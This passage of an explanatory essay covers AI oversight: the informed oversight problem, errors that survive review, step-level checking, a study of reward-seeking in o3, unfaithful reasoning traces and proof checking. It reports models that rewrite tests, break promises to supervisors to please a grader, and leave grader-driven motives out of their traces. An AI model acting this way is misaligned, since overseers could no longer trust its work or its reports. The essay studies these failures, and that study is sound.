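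Peng counted an account as blown up if it fell more than 70% from its peak and did not soon recover, provided that trading losses caused at least half of the fall. The trading-loss condition matters because 65% of the apparent blow-ups were really withdrawals. Peng also excluded days when many accounts crashed together.

For 2,477 leaders who blew up over the next 11 months, there was enough data to compare the start of the losses with three warning signs: a sharp rise in leverage, adding to losing trades at high leverage, and using fewer stop orders, which automatically close a losing trade.

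| Trading behaviour | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Showed no warning sign | 1,706 | 69% |
| Changed before the losses | 216 | 9% |
| Changed at the same time as the losses or later | 546 | 22% |
| Changed, but the start of the losses was unclear | 9 | Less than 1% |

In the 216 cases where behaviour did give a warning, it typically came 13 days before the losses, and in 215 of them the sign was rising leverage.

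Peng also built a more sophisticated detector and tested it on 1,394 accounts not used to design it. It flagged only 2% of the blow-ups in advance and falsely flagged 4% of the stable accounts. Its area under the curve was 0.49, no better than guessing.

Some leaders may have changed their behaviour in ways the data couldn't show. Peng estimated leverage roughly from the flow of orders, without reconstructing how much each account had borrowed, and had only patchy information about stop orders. Other leaders may have been reckless all along, with no change to detect. The study covers only one exchange. Peng works for Mnemox AI, which develops AI for trading, although the result gives little support to anyone selling behavioural monitoring.

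Peng recommends that copiers stop copying once an account has fallen by a set amount. This rule responds to losses rather than predicting them, but on these data it would usually trigger at least as early as behavioural monitoring.

### When the agent knows something the overseer doesn't

An AI agent can build a track record much faster than a fund manager can. If it completes 10,000 independent tasks without a serious failure, an overseer can be 95% confident that its serious failure rate is below about 0.03%. At a million tasks a day, that could still mean up to about 300 serious failures a day. The calculation assumes that future tasks resemble the tests and that the overseer recognises every serious failure.

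In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a reason to doubt that overseers can recognise failures, which he called the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a formal version. Agent $A$ produces an output $y$, and overseer $B$ gives it a reward $B(y)$. The overseer wants the reward to reflect the output's true value, $U(y)$. This works if $B(y)$ is an efficient estimate relative to $A$, meaning that the agent can't predict whether the reward is too high or too low.

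Suppose an overseer wants original short stories and considers a copied one worthless. The agent can write a story worth 6 points, or rework an obscure published story that would deserve 9 if it were original. The overseer can't recognise the source, but knows that about one story in ten is copied, so she takes 10% off every score:

| Story | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 6 | 5.4 |
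| Copied | 0 | 8.1 |

The overseer may write and judge stories better than the agent, but she still rewards copying because only the agent knows where the story came from. As training makes copying more common, her estimate of one in ten also becomes wrong.

In the two-door game, lacking the teacher's information hurt the student's performance. Here the overseer lacks the agent's information, and the agent learns to exploit her mistakes.

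#### Mistakes that remain after training

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies a similar argument to AI agents that do alignment research. Training discourages the mistakes reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper adds that several agents may make the same mistakes because they share training data or parameters, which would make their agreement weak evidence that they are right.

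Suppose an agent's reports contain 90 obvious mistakes and 10 subtle ones. A reviewer catches 90% of the obvious mistakes and 20% of the subtle ones, or 83 of the 100. Training then removes nine-tenths of the obvious mistakes but none of the subtle ones:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 100 | 19 |
| Caught | 83 | About 10 |
| Missed | 17 | About 9 |

The agent has improved, but a reviewer who still expects to catch 83% of mistakes would find 10 and conclude that about two remain, when nine actually remain.

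#### Asking the agent to explain

One possible solution is to let the overseer see how the agent reached its output. LessWrong's copy of the Arbital article *Informed oversight* notes that the overseer would then need to understand something about how the agent thinks.

Another option is to reward the agent for informative explanations as well as good outputs. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that these rewards can conflict. In the example, an honest explanation would lower the copied story's score from 8.1 to 0, so the agent would give one only if the reward for explaining were greater than 8.1.

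### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Early experiments on checking a model's reasoning used math problems because people could judge each step. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared training on whether the final answer was right with training on whether each step was right. Both methods produced about the same share of wrong answers. But to get sound reasoning as well, they needed feedback on the steps, from people or from a model trained to imitate it.

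"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback" reports that its best system gave wrong answers to 12.7% of the problems, compared with 16.8% for the best earlier result. Among solutions with the right answer, the share containing faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. Checking only the answers would have missed this second improvement.

Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that checking steps could also improve the answers. Using harder competition problems, they trained two models to judge solutions, one on people's ratings of each step and the other on final answers alone. Each model then chose the solution it judged best from many attempts at every problem. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, and the one trained on answers did so for 72%.

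Both studies used models that are now far out of date, and neither shows how well people can check steps they don't understand.

Checking only an agent's results can reward the wrong behaviour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on programming tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests. According to Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, both models learned to change the tests instead of solving the tasks. This example doesn't show how well checking the steps would have prevented that.

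### Separating motives that produce the same output

During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's work. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second tendency reward-seeking. Developers can't detect it from ordinary outputs as long as the grader rewards what they want:

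| The model follows | Grader and developers both want honesty | Grader wants the task finished, developers want honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Its developers | Honest | Honest |
| Its grader | Honest | Dishonest if that finishes the task |

To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and company leaders who wanted honesty. For the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted tasks finished. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

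Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and complete a programming task that was difficult without it. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
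| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the late version had followed the company's leaders, the difference would have been negative. The 9% figure shows how misleading an ordinary test could be, because a model that believed its grader wanted honesty would look quite trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could finish its task only by falsifying a report, showed a similar pattern.

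#### Why the beliefs had to conflict

In an early version of the experiment, the documents described only one party's preference. This didn't work, because a model that learns that the grader likes a certain style may assume that users like it too, and could then adopt the style to please either of them. Giving the grader and the other party opposite preferences removes this ambiguity.

The researchers also chose not to state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might not believe them, or might recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

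To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. They then measured how each model's programming style, such as its use of single or double quotation marks, changed with its beliefs about what these parties preferred. The method identified the right party in most cases. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because its training had been less effective.

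In the same style tests on four versions of o3, the grader's influence grew over training, while the balance between the other parties changed little. Redwood's two models also followed the grader more than the originals did. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

The evidence for growth during training comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. A small difference would be hard to interpret, because the model might not have learned the documents' contents or recalled them during the task.

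The researchers changed one possible cause and watched the action, as one might switch on a driver's brake light while the road is clear. But they had to retrain the model to do this, and an outside customer usually can't retrain a closed model.

### What reasoning traces add

A reasoning trace can reveal why an agent produced an output. Højmark and colleagues used traces to find out why the early version of their experiment had failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leaders, had learned from the documents that EU law favored a certain programming style. It reasoned that the leaders would want to comply with the law, so it adopted the style. If the researchers had seen only its code, they might have concluded that the model cared more about EU law than about the company.

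Traces can also help overseers catch misbehaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) found that a monitoring model detected more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions.

But a trace is also an output, and it may be incomplete or misleading. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) showed that when models were given hints that changed their answers, they often didn't mention the hints in their reasoning.

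Højmark and colleagues found similar omissions in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. The two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of their traces, but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42% of runs. So in at least 7% of runs, a model must have acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it in the trace. Even when a trace mentions the grader, the reasoning may not clearly explain the final action.

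Højmark and colleagues also cite supporting evidence from Anthropic, which examined models' activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it runs. In about 5% of sampled training episodes (single attempts at a task), Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of being aware of a grader although neither the prompt nor the trace mentioned one. Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour.

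A trace that reveals a bad motive is therefore useful evidence, but a trace that looks harmless is much weaker evidence of a good motive. Rewarding models for harmless-looking traces could make the traces even less informative, for the same reason that training on a reviewer's objections leaves the mistakes the reviewer misses. Filtering traces has a similar limit, because student models can inherit a teacher's traits from traces that show no detectable sign of them.

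### Outputs that need no trust in their author

Some outputs are easy to check even if the agent is unreliable or dishonest. If an agent reports that 8,051 equals 83 × 97, anyone can check by multiplying the two numbers. The agent may have found them through skill, luck or cheating, but that doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

Machine-checked proofs extend this to much harder problems. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from the rules. The proof can be thousands of lines long and use ideas that no reader understands. An overseer needs to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but doesn't need to trust the author or read the proof.

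This also avoids the informed oversight problem when the only question is whether the theorem is true. The agent may know things the overseer doesn't, but none of them can make a valid proof invalid. The copied story was different because its value depended on where it came from.

Programs fall somewhere in between. A machine-checked proof can show that a program always sorts a list correctly. Ordinary tests show only that it worked on the cases tested, and they didn't show even that for Redwood's models, because the models had changed the tests. Research plans and investment strategies often can't be checked completely before someone has to act on them.

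A good check lets an overseer accept each output without predicting the agent's behaviour. A thousand valid proofs don't make it safe to skip checking the next one, particularly if the agent can tell which proofs will be checked. Checking a proof also doesn't reveal what else the agent did while producing it. If the agent had access to a company's files, the company has to control and monitor that access separately.
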